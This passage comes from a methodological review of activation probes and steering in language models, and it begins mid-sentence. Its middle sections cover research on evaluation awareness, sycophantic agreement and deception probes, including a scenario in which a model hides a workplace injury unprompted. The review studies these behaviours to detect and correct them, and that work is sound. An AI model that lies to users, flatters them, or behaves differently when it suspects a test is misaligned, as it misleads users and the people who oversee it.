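The researchers then replaced the activations at the words "black" and "white" in the pairing prompts with activations recorded at those words in the phrase "Race: black and white". In the aligned 8-billion-parameter model, this reduced the share of biased pairings from 97.3% to 71.2%. Replacing activations in early layers worked best, and replacing them only after layer 18 had little or no effect. Fine-tuning the model to treat the two words as racial terms lowered the share further, to 42.4%. The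 paper's introduction attributes a 54.9% reduction to the injected activations, but that figure matches the percentage-point drop from fine-tuning.

The intervention is good evidence that the model's interpretation of the words affects its answers, but the reason for the effect is less certain. Sun and colleagues propose that recognising race triggers the model's safety training, which then suppresses the biased answer. But the inserted activations come from a phrase that contains the word "Race", so they may carry a general signal that the topic is sensitive. The paper also counts a pairing as biased whenever someone could plausibly interpret it as racial, so its figures include pairings in which the model may only have been following colour symbolism.

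The practical risk with a contrastive dataset is that a direction labelled as race actually represents colour. This is most likely when the texts are single words or short phrases. "A Black engineer" is much less ambiguous, and names are less ambiguous still, though they bring in the other confounds described earlier. Researchers can run the same test on their own texts by taking the activation at the identity word and inserting it into a question about what the word refers to.

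Even a direction that represents race can contain a lot of other information. Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, trained probes for race and ethnicity on the final-layer residual stream of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The training texts were machine-written statements about minority groups, and the probes were correct about 75% of the time. To interpret each probe's direction, they listed the output words it made most likely. For Mistral-7B, the Latino direction produced Mexico, Salvador, Colombia and Chile, which are places rather than descriptions of people.

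A similar mixture appeared in individual neurons whose outputs pointed in nearly the same directions as the probes. One neuron linked to Asian identity in Llama-3.1-8B favoured Chinese surnames, and one linked to Black identity favoured Jamaica, Trinidad and jazz. In all three models, some neurons linked to Native Americans favoured words about colonialism.

The kind of cue also mattered in Hu and colleagues' study of clinical notes, which either named a patient's race or only implied it, for example by mentioning a language or country of origin. For Black patients, explicit mentions were linked to words such as "African", and implicit ones to "Haiti" and "Caribbean". For White patients, implicit mentions were linked to "Russia" and "Moscow", presumably because notes mention a White patient's language or origin mainly when the patient is an immigrant. A direction built from implicit cues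 could therefore largely represent immigration.

In the training data, the statements about minority groups also confound group with stereotype, because writers of hostile statements tend to use different stereotypes for different groups. A crossed version, with every statement applied to every group, would show whether the associations with places and history remain when the statements are the same.

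### An interaction between gender and personality

In *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi*, Kumar, Gautam and colleagues (2026) crossed gender with behavioural traits, but measured only what the models wrote. They told six models to play a man or a woman in one of 50 Indian occupations and write a short work document, such as a nurse's patient report. They also gave the characters one of 18 personalities, each defined by a high or low level of one of nine traits, including Machiavellianism (calculated manipulation) and psychopathy (impulsive and callous behaviour). Every personality appeared with both genders, in every occupation and in both languages. Including baseline documents with no assigned personality, the dataset contained 23,400 texts.

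They scored each text for gender-stereotyped wording. A separate sentence-embedding model turned each sentence into a vector. The sentence's score was its similarity to the average vector for stereotypically male language minus its similarity to the average for stereotypically female language. The most extreme sentence determined the text's score.

Machiavellianism and psychopathy both moved the wording towards the male stereotype. The effects had the same direction for male and female characters but were larger for male ones, which is an interaction between trait and gender.

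The evidence for this interaction is weaker than it could be because Kumar, Gautam and colleagues ran separate regressions for male and female characters and compared the coefficients. The regressions they describe have no term for the product of gender and personality, which would have estimated the interaction directly, with its margin of error. The data are fully crossed, so adding the term would be simple.

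The score also has the fault described at the start of this section, because it represents gender partly by typical behaviour. Its male word list includes "decisive" and "dominates", and its female list includes "empathetic" and "supports". A character who manipulates and dominates people will therefore score as more male even if the text has nothing to do with gender. This could explain much of the main effect of Machiavellianism, but it does not by itself explain why the effect was larger for men, since the same behaviour should raise the score equally for both genders.

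One possible reason is that the models wrote different behaviour for men and women with the same personality. The paper gives an example with two highly psychopathic domestic workers. The woman secretly sells her employers' cooking oil and plans to put extra spices in their food to upset their stomachs. The man orders biryani at the household's expense and wants to show his employers "who's boss". Two stories can't establish a pattern, but they show how an interaction between gender and personality could enter a contrastive dataset. A psychopathy direction averaged over such texts would mix covert harm with open defiance, and might not represent either character well. The deference dataset avoids this by giving women and men identical replies.

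### Texts that could fill the gap

The closest existing work with activations is Van Koevering and Field's study of speech style and the gender of a name. They reported the accuracy of their probes but not the average activation for each of the four combinations of style and gender, so their results don't give the main effects or the interaction as vectors.

A researcher could obtain those vectors by running the stories by Kumar, Gautam and colleagues, who say they are releasing the full set, through an open model and recording its activations. For each combination of high or low psychopathy and man or woman, there are 100 stories from each of the six models, one for each of 50 occupations in each of two languages. Pairing the stories by occupation would give 50 independent units, the same as the number of scenarios in the deference dataset.

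She would have to leave out the original instructions, because they name both the personality and the gender. Some of the English texts might then not show the writer's gender, since a sentence like "I cleaned the kitchen" could come from anyone. The Hindi texts are more promising, because Hindi verbs and adjectives often mark gender. For the English texts, she could add a short introduction that states the writer's gender, and use the same introduction for both levels of psychopathy.

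## What has been found about lying, flattery and awareness of being tested?

The studies in this section record activations, and several come closer to the four-cell deference dataset than any study of social identity does. Each tries to separate a behaviour or belief from something that usually accompanies it. For example, tests of a model usually look like exam questions, and models that lie in experiments have often been told to lie. In research on lying, the accompanying feature can also be an identity, the character a model is playing. A model playing a flat-earther gives false answers about the shape of the Earth, so a lie detector trained on those answers might only detect the flat-earther character.

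Some datasets contain every combination of the two features. Others contain only the combinations that go against the usual association. Datasets of the second kind can expose a bad direction, but they can't show that a good one is free of the accompanying feature.

### Tests and exam formats

A model that can tell a test from ordinary use might behave better during the test, so researchers look for signs of this "evaluation awareness" in activations. They usually train a probe to distinguish benchmark questions from messages people sent to chatbots. But benchmark questions have a distinctive layout, such as four lettered options, so the probe could learn to detect the layout instead of evaluation awareness.

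Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, crossed context (evaluation or deployment, meaning ordinary use) with format (benchmark or casual):

| | Evaluation | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | Questions from the benchmarks MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | ShareGPT messages that a language model rewrote as benchmark questions |
| Casual format | Opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a test of reasoning about conversations | Opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations |

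The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters and the ShareGPT messages only 113, so Devbunova sampled messages to match the lengths, which left 1,076 of each. The rewriting model sometimes filled in an answer, and Devbunova removed these. Logistic regression probes then read the activation at the last token of each prompt in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One probe learned from the usual contrast, benchmark questions against casual user messages, and another learned from all four cells. At layer 24, they classified these shares of the prompts as evaluation:

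| Training data | Benchmark questions | MuTual lines | User messages | Rewritten user messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual contrast | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four cells | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The results were nearly the same from layer 8 to layer 31. The usual probe had clearly learned the benchmark format, because it classified almost every message rewritten in that format as a test. Formal language was not responsible, because when Devbunova had the messages rewritten in an academic tone without the benchmark layout, the probe classified almost none of them as tests.

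Devbunova's conclusion that the usual training data can't separate evaluation from format is well supported. She doesn't claim that models lack evaluation awareness. Her suggestion that the probe trained on all four cells learned to recognise evaluation is less certain. Both deployment cells come from ShareGPT and neither evaluation cell does, so the probe might have learned what ShareGPT users tend to ask about.

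Two results make this explanation more plausible. The probe classified every opening line it was given from MuTual dialogues as evaluation, even though a line without the rest of the exercise gives a model little reason to think it is being tested. The probe also classified all 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, which researchers use to test whether models refuse harmful requests, as deployment. A probe that detected evaluation would probably have flagged some of these prompts, unless the model doesn't recognise them as tests.

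A better dataset would include each task written in all four ways. For example, the same fraction problem could be phrased as an exam question or as a casual message, and each version could follow a sentence saying that either a user or an evaluator sent it.

### Sixteen matched pairs

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) uses 16 pairs of prompts from an earlier study by Hua and colleagues. Both prompts in a pair contain the same task, but one says that the model is talking to a real user and the other that it is talking to an AI evaluator. The difference between the mean activations for the two kinds of prompt gives a direction for each layer.

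They then tested whether the direction separated 100 user messages from 100 prompts in MASK, a benchmark for honesty. In all six models, which had between 7 and 49 billion parameters, the direction at the best layer had a better than 0.7 chance of putting a randomly chosen user message and MASK prompt in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect separation would score 1.

Matching rules out layout, topic and length as sources of the direction, but it doesn't show that the direction represents being tested. The pairs still differ in words such as "evaluator" and "user", so the direction could represent the topic of evaluation, just as a deference direction could partly represent the word "defer".

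Matching the training pairs does not control for differences between the test sets. Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that the user messages and the MASK prompts still differ in topic, style and length, but argue that a direction from clean pairs is unlikely to depend much on such features. Random directions scored about 0.5, so not just any direction separates the test sets. But a direction for evaluation could also respond to other features of MASK, whose prompts often assign the model a role and pressure it to mislead. A stricter control would use a direction from 16 matched pairs for an unrelated contrast, such as morning and evening.

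Some of the results are hard to explain if the direction represents being tested. At several layers, mainly in the Olmo models, the ranking score fell below 0.5. In the middle layers of Nemotron, the 49-billion-parameter model, averaging over all prompt tokens gave a score of about 0.3. The direction there ordered MASK and user messages the opposite way from the other benchmarks, GSM8K and TruthfulQA.

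Heidari and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 rate how clearly each model's output showed awareness of being tested, from 0 to 3. At least 93.9% of each model's outputs scored 0, and for most models the direction predicted the ratings no better than a random one. Steering towards evaluation raised the average rating by between 0.2 and 1.5 points in three of the four models they steered, so the direction does affect what the models write, but a direction for the topic of evaluation would probably have the same effect.

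Role-playing also made the ratings less reliable. A second version of the judge, with looser instructions and a scale from 0 to 100, rated 57% to 67% of outputs from fine-tuned Olmo models positive, compared with 3% to 6% for the original judge. Most of the additional cases were outputs in which the model reasoned about the role it had to play. The researchers read 80 such outputs and found only four that mentioned being tested.

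### Agreeing with a user who is wrong

Sycophantic and genuine agreement can look identical, since in both the model repeats what the user said. They differ in whether the user is right. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) varied whether the user is right separately from whether the model agrees. In a typical text, a user says they believe 18 − 12 = 5 and asks what the model thinks.

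| | User is right | User is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model agrees | Genuine agreement | Sycophantic agreement |
| Model disagrees | Incorrect disagreement | Correct disagreement |

They also varied whether the reply praised the user. To make the praise clearly excessive, they introduced users as professors, who don't deserve to be called brilliant for a simple subtraction. They note that the same praise might be genuine for a five-year-old. The praise direction therefore comes from one kind of user, and a researcher would have to vary praise and the user's identity independently to find out whether the direction applies to other users.

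There were nine datasets. The largest had 8,000 arithmetic items. The other eight had about 4,000 each and were adapted from Marks and Tegmark's statements:

- cities and their countries, in positive and negated forms
- Spanish words and their English meanings, in positive and negated forms
- which of two numbers is larger, and which is smaller
- common factual claims, and counterfactual ones

Vennemeyer and colleagues kept only questions that the model reliably answered correctly when the user gave no opinion, so a false answer was unlikely to come from a lack of knowledge. For each behaviour, they took the average activation over the texts that showed it and subtracted the average over all the other texts.

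In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical in the early layers, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. The similarity began to fall around layer 10, reached about 0.07 by layer 25, and rose moderately from layer 30. The praise direction's similarity to both stayed below 0.2 at every layer. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same general pattern.

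Steering changed each behaviour with little effect on the other two. The table gives the average change across layers, in percentage points, followed in brackets by the largest change in a behaviour that Vennemeyer and colleagues were not steering:

| Model | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 16.6 (1.0) | 8.7 (0.4) | 9.3 (0.4) |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.4 (1.5) | 4.1 (0.2) | 3.9 (0.0) |
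| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1 (0.6) | 7.6 (2.2) | 38.8 (7.9) |

The effects were smaller on TruthfulQA questions with a user's opinion attached, where Qwen3-30B agreed with a false claim 49.8% of the time before steering. Steering strongly along the sycophancy direction raised this rate by 2.9 percentage points, and steering in the opposite direction lowered it by 4.5. Genuine agreement changed by no more than 0.2 points.

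These results show that a researcher can reduce agreement with false claims without reducing flattery or agreement with true claims. They don't show that the model has a special representation of sycophancy, because the grid contains a third trait, the truth of the model's own answer. This trait is the interaction between agreement and the user being right, since the model's answer is true when it agrees with a user who is right and false when it agrees with one who is wrong.

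Suppose the model represents only two things, agreement with a vector A and a true answer with a vector T, and that the four cells are equal in size. Leaving out the baseline, genuine agreement is A + T, sycophantic agreement is A, correct disagreement is T and incorrect disagreement is 0. Comparing each kind of agreement with the average of the other three cells gives

sycophantic direction = A − ⅓[(A + T) + T + 0] = ⅔(A − T),

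genuine direction = (A + T) − ⅓[A + T + 0] = ⅔(A + T).

If A and T are perpendicular and T is 7% as long as A, the cosine similarity between these directions is 0.99. If T is 93% as long, the similarity is 0.07. The separation by layer 25 could therefore come from the model computing that 18 − 12 = 5 is false, even if nothing in its activations is specific to sycophancy.

The same two vectors could explain the selective steering. Adding A − T pushes the model towards agreeing and towards false answers. These two pushes reinforce each other when the user is wrong but conflict when the user is right, because agreeing then means giving a true answer.

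Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty and deception, but their dataset contains the cases needed to investigate it. A researcher could subtract the average activation for incorrect disagreement from the average for sycophantic agreement, since both answers are false, and the average for correct disagreement from the average for genuine agreement, since both are true. If both subtractions gave the same vector, agreement and truth would be enough to explain the four averages. If not, the model would also be representing whether the user is right.

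### Lying with and without an instruction

Experimenters often get a model to lie by telling it to, whereas a deployed model that deceives its users usually does so without being told. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compares the two in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In one instructed example, the model runs a fleet of delivery vehicles and has information that a delivery needed remote help. It is instructed to answer deceptively when a user asks whether the vehicle completed the delivery without help. In a spontaneous example, the model compiles a factory's safety logs and has information that reporting an injury will bring heavy fines. A user asks about the injury, and the model has no instruction to hide it.

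Each setting contains honest and deceptive responses, so the design crosses deception with instruction. Luikham distinguished fabrication (stating something false) from omission (leaving out something relevant). Over the response tokens at layer 35, the instructed and spontaneous directions had a cosine similarity of 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission, compared with about 0.011 for random directions.

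Luikham then projected out the setting direction, removing the component that distinguishes instructed from spontaneous texts. A later section explains this method. The similarity between the deception directions increased, although the text doesn't give the size of the increase. This can happen if the setting was making the directions look less alike. For example, if the instructed direction is (2, 1) and the spontaneous one is (2, −1), with the second entry representing the setting, their similarity is 0.6. Removing the second entry raises it to 1. The result suggests that the original resemblance didn't come from the setting direction.

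Detection transferred better from spontaneous to instructed deception than the other way round:

| Probe trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed responses | Instructed responses | 100% |
| Spontaneous responses | Instructed responses | 98.0% |
| Spontaneous responses | Spontaneous responses | 93.4% |
| Instructed prompts | Spontaneous responses | 89.3% |

When the probes were also used to classify the type of deception, those trained on instructed responses recognised only 16.4% of spontaneous fabrications and 39.3% of spontaneous omissions.

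The two settings also differ in how the responses were labelled. Luikham labelled instructed responses by what the prompt asked for, while a judge model read and labelled the spontaneous ones. Luikham suggests that the judge's noisier labels might have made the spontaneous probes rely less on details of their own setting. Labelling both sets with the same judge would help show how much the labels matter.

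The spontaneous responses also come from different scenarios, and those that led the model to lie might have had something else in common. But probes trained and tested on the spontaneous data were right only 53% of the time at the last token of the prompt, before the model had answered. So the scenarios that led to lies were not easy to distinguish from the others, at least at that token.

Yet directions from the last prompt token steered best. The spontaneous and instructed directions there were almost unrelated, with similarities of 0.052 for fabrication and 0.008 for omission, but both made the model deceive. Without an instruction to lie, the model's average fabrication score was 6.2 out of 100. Adding the instructed direction raised it to 84.8, and adding the spontaneous direction raised it to 45.9. For omission, the spontaneous direction had the larger effect, raising the score from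 49.7 to 87.8, while the instructed direction raised it to 75.5. Very different directions can produce much the same behaviour, as Braun also found with different prompt formats.

### Lie detectors and played characters

A model playing a conspiracy theorist might say that the 1969 Moon landing was staged on a film set. A lie detector could flag this as false or accept it as what the character believes. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues count it as a lie because it contradicts what the model says as its default Assistant. They argue that the statement can mislead a user whatever the model's reason for saying it.

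The researchers wrote system prompts for 15 characters, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a wizard from the Harry Potter books. Three models each answered 1,486 factual questions twice, once as the Assistant and once as a character who would get the answer wrong, which gave 8,916 responses. A detector could tell the true answers from the false ones in these data by the system prompt alone, so the researchers made a second version that placed both answers after the character's prompt, as if the model had written each while playing the character. In this version, a detector has to use the answers themselves because the prompt is the same for both.

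Three further datasets set truth against something that usually accompanies it:

- **Likelihood.** The model sees 16 rounds of a quiz in which a false answer earns a point and a true one earns nothing. Most of the earlier answers are false, so in round 17 the model finds the false answer more likely.
- **A character's belief.** The model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13. The prompt says that the reply may agree or disagree with her. The true answer, 42, contradicts Nora, and the false answer, 13, agrees with her.
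- **Compliance.** The model has to put the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer appears as (13), which breaks the rule, and the false answer as [11], which follows it. In other examples the rule requires parentheses, so the shape of the bracket doesn't reveal the truth.

Nora's prompt states what she believes without telling the model what to answer, so it separates the character's belief from the model's instructions. A flat-earther prompt suggests both at once.

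The table gives ranking scores for nine earlier probes and a new one in Llama 3.3 70B. A score of 1 means the probe always ranked true answers above false ones, and 0 means it always ranked them below.

| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Character's prompt for both | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
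| The same statements as chat replies | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Facts after instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Characters with a reason to be honest or deceive | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
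| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Nora's belief misled only one of the earlier probes, the one based on "Are you being deceptive?", which scored in reverse on several tests. Compliance misled eight of the nine earlier probes in Llama, where they usually ranked the false answer higher. Seven of the nine scored below 0.5 for compliance in Gemma 3 27B, but only four did in Gemma 4 31B. The effect of a character's belief also varied between models. The probe trained on statements as chat replies scored 0.00 for Nora in Gemma 3 and 1.00 in Gemma 4.

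The new probe is trained on the same kind of statements as the earlier ones, plus questions with an instruction to answer wrongly. For example, the system prompt tells the model to answer "No" to every question, and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data include both answers, and "Yes" counts as honest even though it disobeys the instruction. With these questions added, the compliance score rose from 0.11 to 1.00.

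As von Klinski and colleagues say, this success is unsurprising because they designed the training data to separate truth from compliance. The results for characters the models played are better evidence, since the probe never trained on them. Its average ranking score for these characters was at least 0.90 in all three models, with either prompt arrangement. Fictional characters were the hardest, and the score was 0.69 for the wizard in Gemma 3 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

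In Gemma 4, the probe based on "Did you lie?" scored at least 0.99 on all three reversed tests but only 0.17 when both answers followed the character's prompt, so there must be some other confound.

### What a reversed correlation can show

The three tests reverse a correlation between traits but don't include every combination of them. The compliance data contain true answers that break the rule and false answers that follow it, but no true answers that follow the rule, such as [13], or false answers that break it, such as (11).

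Let T be the amount that truth adds to a probe's score and C the amount that compliance adds. In ordinary data, where true answers also comply, true and false answers differ by T + C. In the reversed data, where the false answers comply instead, they differ by T − C. A ranking score below 0.5 on the reversed data suggests that compliance adds more than truth. A perfect score shows only that truth adds more, and compliance may still have a large effect. For example, if truth adds 3 points and compliance adds 2, every true answer in the reversed data scores 3 and every false one scores 2, so the ranking is perfect.

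Adding the two missing combinations would give a crossed dataset, which a researcher could use to estimate T and C separately. She would still have to check for other differences. In the quiz, for instance, the more likely answer is also the one that earns a point, so a probe that fails might be detecting the reward.

The character data already contain more combinations of truth and played identity than the three reversed tests. As a further check, von Klinski and colleagues placed both the true and the false answer after the Assistant's prompt, which gives all four combinations when added to the version with the character's prompt. In Llama, the probe based on "Did you lie?" scored 0.99 after the Assistant's prompt and 0.33 after the character's, so its ability to detect false answers depended heavily on which identity the model was playing.

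A researcher could use these texts to compute main effects and an interaction, as she would for deference and gender. But the false answers would still differ from the true ones in voice. The conspiracy theorist says it is "obvious" that the government faked the landing, while the Assistant refers to evidence and expert consensus. Each answer has the same wording after both prompts, so crossing truth with the prompt does not separate truth from the style of the character who first gave the answer. She could separate them by adding true answers in the conspiracy theorist's voice and false ones in the Assistant's.

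## What can be done when the two traits were not crossed?

A researcher using texts that someone else collected may be unable to write the missing combinations. She can then try to remove the identity from the behaviour direction, the activations, or a classifier trained on the activations. Each method requires information about the identity that the original texts may not contain.

### Subtracting an identity direction

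Let v be the measured behaviour direction and u an identity direction. Projection subtracts from v its component along u:

v′ = v − [(v · u) / (u · u)] u,

where the dot means multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding the products. The result is perpendicular to u.

In the 80/20 transcripts, v is (2, 1.8). Suppose the researcher gets u = (0, 3) from other texts, in which women and men defer equally often. Then v · u is 5.4 and u · u is 9, so she subtracts 5.4/9 = 0.6 times u from v and gets (2, 0), the true direction.

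This works because u is correct and vB is perpendicular to vI. Suppose instead that vB is (2, 1) and the researcher has measured it perfectly. Projection still subtracts (0, 1) and leaves (2, 0), so she loses part of the behaviour. This is harmless if she only wants a detector, because a score along (2, 0) doesn't depend on gender and still separates deferential from assertive speakers. But if she steers with (2, 0), it moves an assertive man from (0, 0) to (2, 0), while real deferential men are at (2, 1).

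She might sometimes want to remove the overlap, for instance if it exists only because the model uses deference as evidence that the speaker is a woman, as in an earlier example. The calculation is the same either way, so she has to decide what the overlap represents.

Projection also goes wrong if she computes u from the same unbalanced transcripts, where the gender direction is (1.2, 3). Projecting this vector out of (2, 1.8) overcorrects, giving about (1.10, −0.44). The original direction was 42° from vB, and the new one is 22° from it on the other side. To move a speaker all the way from assertive to deferential, she would need to add the new vector about 1.8 times, which would also move the speaker 27% of the way from woman to man.

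The overcorrected vector is still a better detector than the original direction. Without noise, and with the cut-off halfway between the two groups' averages, it classifies all 200 speakers correctly, whereas the original got 40 wrong. But women now score 1.3 points lower than men who behave the same way.

If every transcript has a gender label, the researcher can avoid the overcorrection. The behaviour direction is vB + 0.6 vI and the gender direction is vI + 0.6 vB, so

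v − 0.6u = (1 − 0.36) vB = (1.28, 0),

and dividing by 0.64 gives (2, 0). The 0.6 comes from counting speakers, while projection used 0.75, which it calculated from the angle and lengths of the two vectors. With those labels, though, she could simply average the four cells, as described earlier.

Neither calculation works if every deferential speaker is a woman and every assertive speaker is a man. Both directions are then (2, 3), so subtracting one from the other gives (0, 0).

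### Gender, age and framing in a dictator game

*Computational Basis of LLM's Decision Making in Social Simulation* (Ma, 2025) applied projection to a game in which one player decides how much money to give another. Ma prompted Llama 3.1 8B to play a man or a woman aged 20 to 60, and varied whether the player could only give money or could also take it, and whether the two players would meet afterwards. Ma drew all four values at random for each of the 1,000 prompts, so the traits were already crossed, apart from chance imbalances.

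For each trait, Ma computed a difference in means and then projected out the other traits' vectors. Ma's stated reason is that the model may associate being female with being younger if the two often occur together in its training text. Projection removes this kind of association, which random prompts don't, but only by discarding a real part of how the model represents gender, as in the (2, 1) example.

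A further vector, for the decision itself, was the average activation when the model gave $10 minus the average when it gave nothing. The model made this choice, so it could not be randomised, and the odds of giving were 2.9 times as high when the game allowed only giving. The decision vector therefore partly reflects the framing. Its cosine similarity with the framing vector was close to 1, so it may represent the rules of the game more than generosity.

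To steer the model, Ma added only the projection of the cleaned gender vector onto the decision vector. Any such projection is a multiple of the decision vector, so adding it pushed the model towards or away from giving and didn't change gender itself. The push was small because the cleaned gender vector had almost no component in that direction.

Ma tried 61 steering strengths at each of 31 layers, with 1,000 trials for each of the 1,891 combinations. In 320 of them, playing a woman had a statistically significant effect on whether the model gave anything. The effect was positive in 315 of the 320, even when the steering was supposed to push away from "female", and its size barely correlated with the steering strength. Ma attributes this to complex interactions inside the model.

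A simpler explanation is that steering changed nothing. Without steering, the coefficient for playing a woman was 0.21, with a standard error of about 0.19. If 0.21 was the true effect and steering did not alter it, about a fifth of the runs would still reach significance, nearly all of them with a positive coefficient. In the experiment, 17% of runs reached significance. This is therefore weak evidence both that the vector altered the influence of gender and that one can steer gender without affecting the other traits.

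### Concept erasure

Concept erasure changes the activations so that a classifier can no longer predict a trait from them. Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) set out the theory for linear classifiers in *Representation Surgery*. They restate an earlier theorem that a linear classifier can predict a trait better than one that ignores the activations exactly when the groups' average activations differ. A researcher can therefore erase gender in this sense by making the average activations for women and men equal.

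Setting every activation to zero would do that, but would destroy everything else too. A method called LEACE makes the smallest change that works, measured by the average squared distance between old and new activations. For a trait with two values, it amounts to this:

1. Estimate from each activation how female the speaker is, using a linear score on which women and men differ by 1 on average.
2. Take the difference between the average activations for women and for men.
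3. Move each activation back along that difference in proportion to its score, measured from the overall average.

In the 80/20 transcripts, the difference is (1.2, 3). Without noise, the second entry gives the gender exactly, so every woman moves by half of this vector in one direction and every man by half in the other:

| Speaker | Before erasure | After erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive man | (0, 0) | (0.6, 1.5) |
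| Assertive woman | (0, 3) | (−0.6, 1.5) |
| Deferential man | (2, 0) | (2.6, 1.5) |
| Deferential woman | (2, 3) | (1.4, 1.5) |

Women and men now have the same average, (1, 1.5), as the theorem requires. But a woman looks less deferential than a man who behaves the same way, by 1.2 in the first entry, whether both are deferential or both are assertive.

LEACE worked as designed here. If it had removed only the second entry, women would still have averaged 1.6 in the first entry and men 0.4, so a classifier could have used deference to guess gender. When women defer more often in the data, no method can make gender unpredictable while leaving deference intact. To get an accurate deference direction, researchers should compute the erasure from texts in which the two traits are independent, then apply it to the transcripts.

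Erasing a trait is also different from steering away from it. Singh and colleagues point out, for example, that a model that can no longer distinguish toxic from harmless text might produce more toxic text, because it can no longer avoid it. Steering instead moves only the toxic group's activations towards the harmless group's. They proved that adding the difference in means is the smallest such change that makes the two groups' averages match.

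Even after the averages are matched, women's activations might still vary along different directions from men's, and a non-linear classifier could use that difference. Singh and colleagues therefore derived a second steering function that also matches the covariance, meaning how much the entries vary and how they vary together. The covariance is harder to estimate than the average, because an activation with 4,096 entries has more than eight million variances and covariances.

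### Removing one probe direction after another

Iterative nullspace projection, the repeated probing and removal described earlier, takes a different route to erasure. If w is the list of weights in the current probe, each round multiplies the activations by

P = I − wwᵀ / (w · w),

where I leaves a vector unchanged and the second term picks out its component along w. The researcher stops when a new probe does no better than chance. As an earlier section explained, this can also remove some of a trait that she wants to keep.

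In *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection for Modulation*, Malik and ElSherief (2026) used this method to isolate six personas, including an Indian assistant, a frustrated one, and one that uses emoji. They gave the models 350 maths problems with and without each persona's instruction and averaged the activations over all input tokens. The method removed 18 to 23 directions per persona at layer 20 of Llama 3 8B, and 26 to 36 in Qwen2.5 7B.

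The theorem above implies that removing only the difference in means would have made the averages equal in the data used to compute that difference. The iterative method needs more than one round because a probe's direction usually differs from the difference in means. For the emoji persona in Llama, the first probe's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.76 with the difference in means. After 22 rounds, the removed directions accounted for about 90% of the squared length of the difference in means.

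Malik and ElSherief then tested what was left in Llama's activations. Linear probes identified the persona 49% to 55% of the time, where guessing would be right half the time. Two kinds of non-linear probe identified it 63% to 79% of the time. Later layers of the model are also non-linear, so they could in principle recover a trait that linear probes can't find.

They also used the removed directions for steering. They split each activation into a persona part and a remainder, then multiplied the persona part by a chosen factor:

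h′ = h_content + β h_persona.

A β of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, a larger β exaggerates the persona, and a smaller one suppresses it. This method adjusts the change to how strongly the persona is already present, whereas adding a fixed vector makes the same change every time. When used to suppress the Indian persona in Llama, the method lowered a judge model's rating of Indian cultural content by 79%, compared with less than 1% for the difference in means.

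These directions don't separate identity from behaviour. The Indian assistant's prompt is an instruction to respond as an Indian assistant would, so whatever manner of speaking the model associates with Indians is part of the persona. The averages also include the words of the instruction, which the persona vectors procedure described earlier leaves out. Removing such directions would be risky for a researcher who wants to remove only the nationality and keep the manner of speaking.

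### Race and gender in hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, removed identity directions from models as they screened job applicants. The models read real résumés with names that suggested a Black or White, male or female candidate, and decided whether to offer an interview. The prompts told the models not to discriminate.

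In a simple version of the task, four open models treated the groups almost equally. Gaps appeared when the prompt included details of a company, such as its location and culture. Mistral Small 24B's gap in interview rates grew from 2 to 11 percentage points. Where there was a bias, it consistently favoured Black over White candidates and women over men.

To get the identity directions, Karvonen and Marks used a separate, machine-written dataset of decision scenarios in which only the person's race or gender changed. They took the difference in means, divided each entry by its standard deviation so that highly variable entries wouldn't dominate, and scaled the result to a length of 1. With u as this direction, they replaced every activation h by

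h′ = h − (h · u − b) u,

at every layer and token position, subtracting one such term for race and one for gender. The number b is halfway between the two groups' average scores along u. After the edit for one trait, every activation has the same score, b, along that trait's direction.

This is called affine editing. Plain projection is the special case in which b is zero, and it can do more damage. Suppose men score 40 along the gender direction and women 43, because all activations share a large baseline. Projection moves both groups to zero, a shift of at least 40 that takes the activations outside their normal range. Affine editing moves both groups to 41.5, a shift of only 1.5. In early trials, plain projection left Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers. Karvonen and Marks thought the models' unusually large activations might be the cause.

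With affine editing, the gaps in interview rates were typically below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. The models lost some general ability, as measured by MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam:

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92% | 79.82% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.67% | 75.19% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.29% | 76.18% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.19% | 69.48% |

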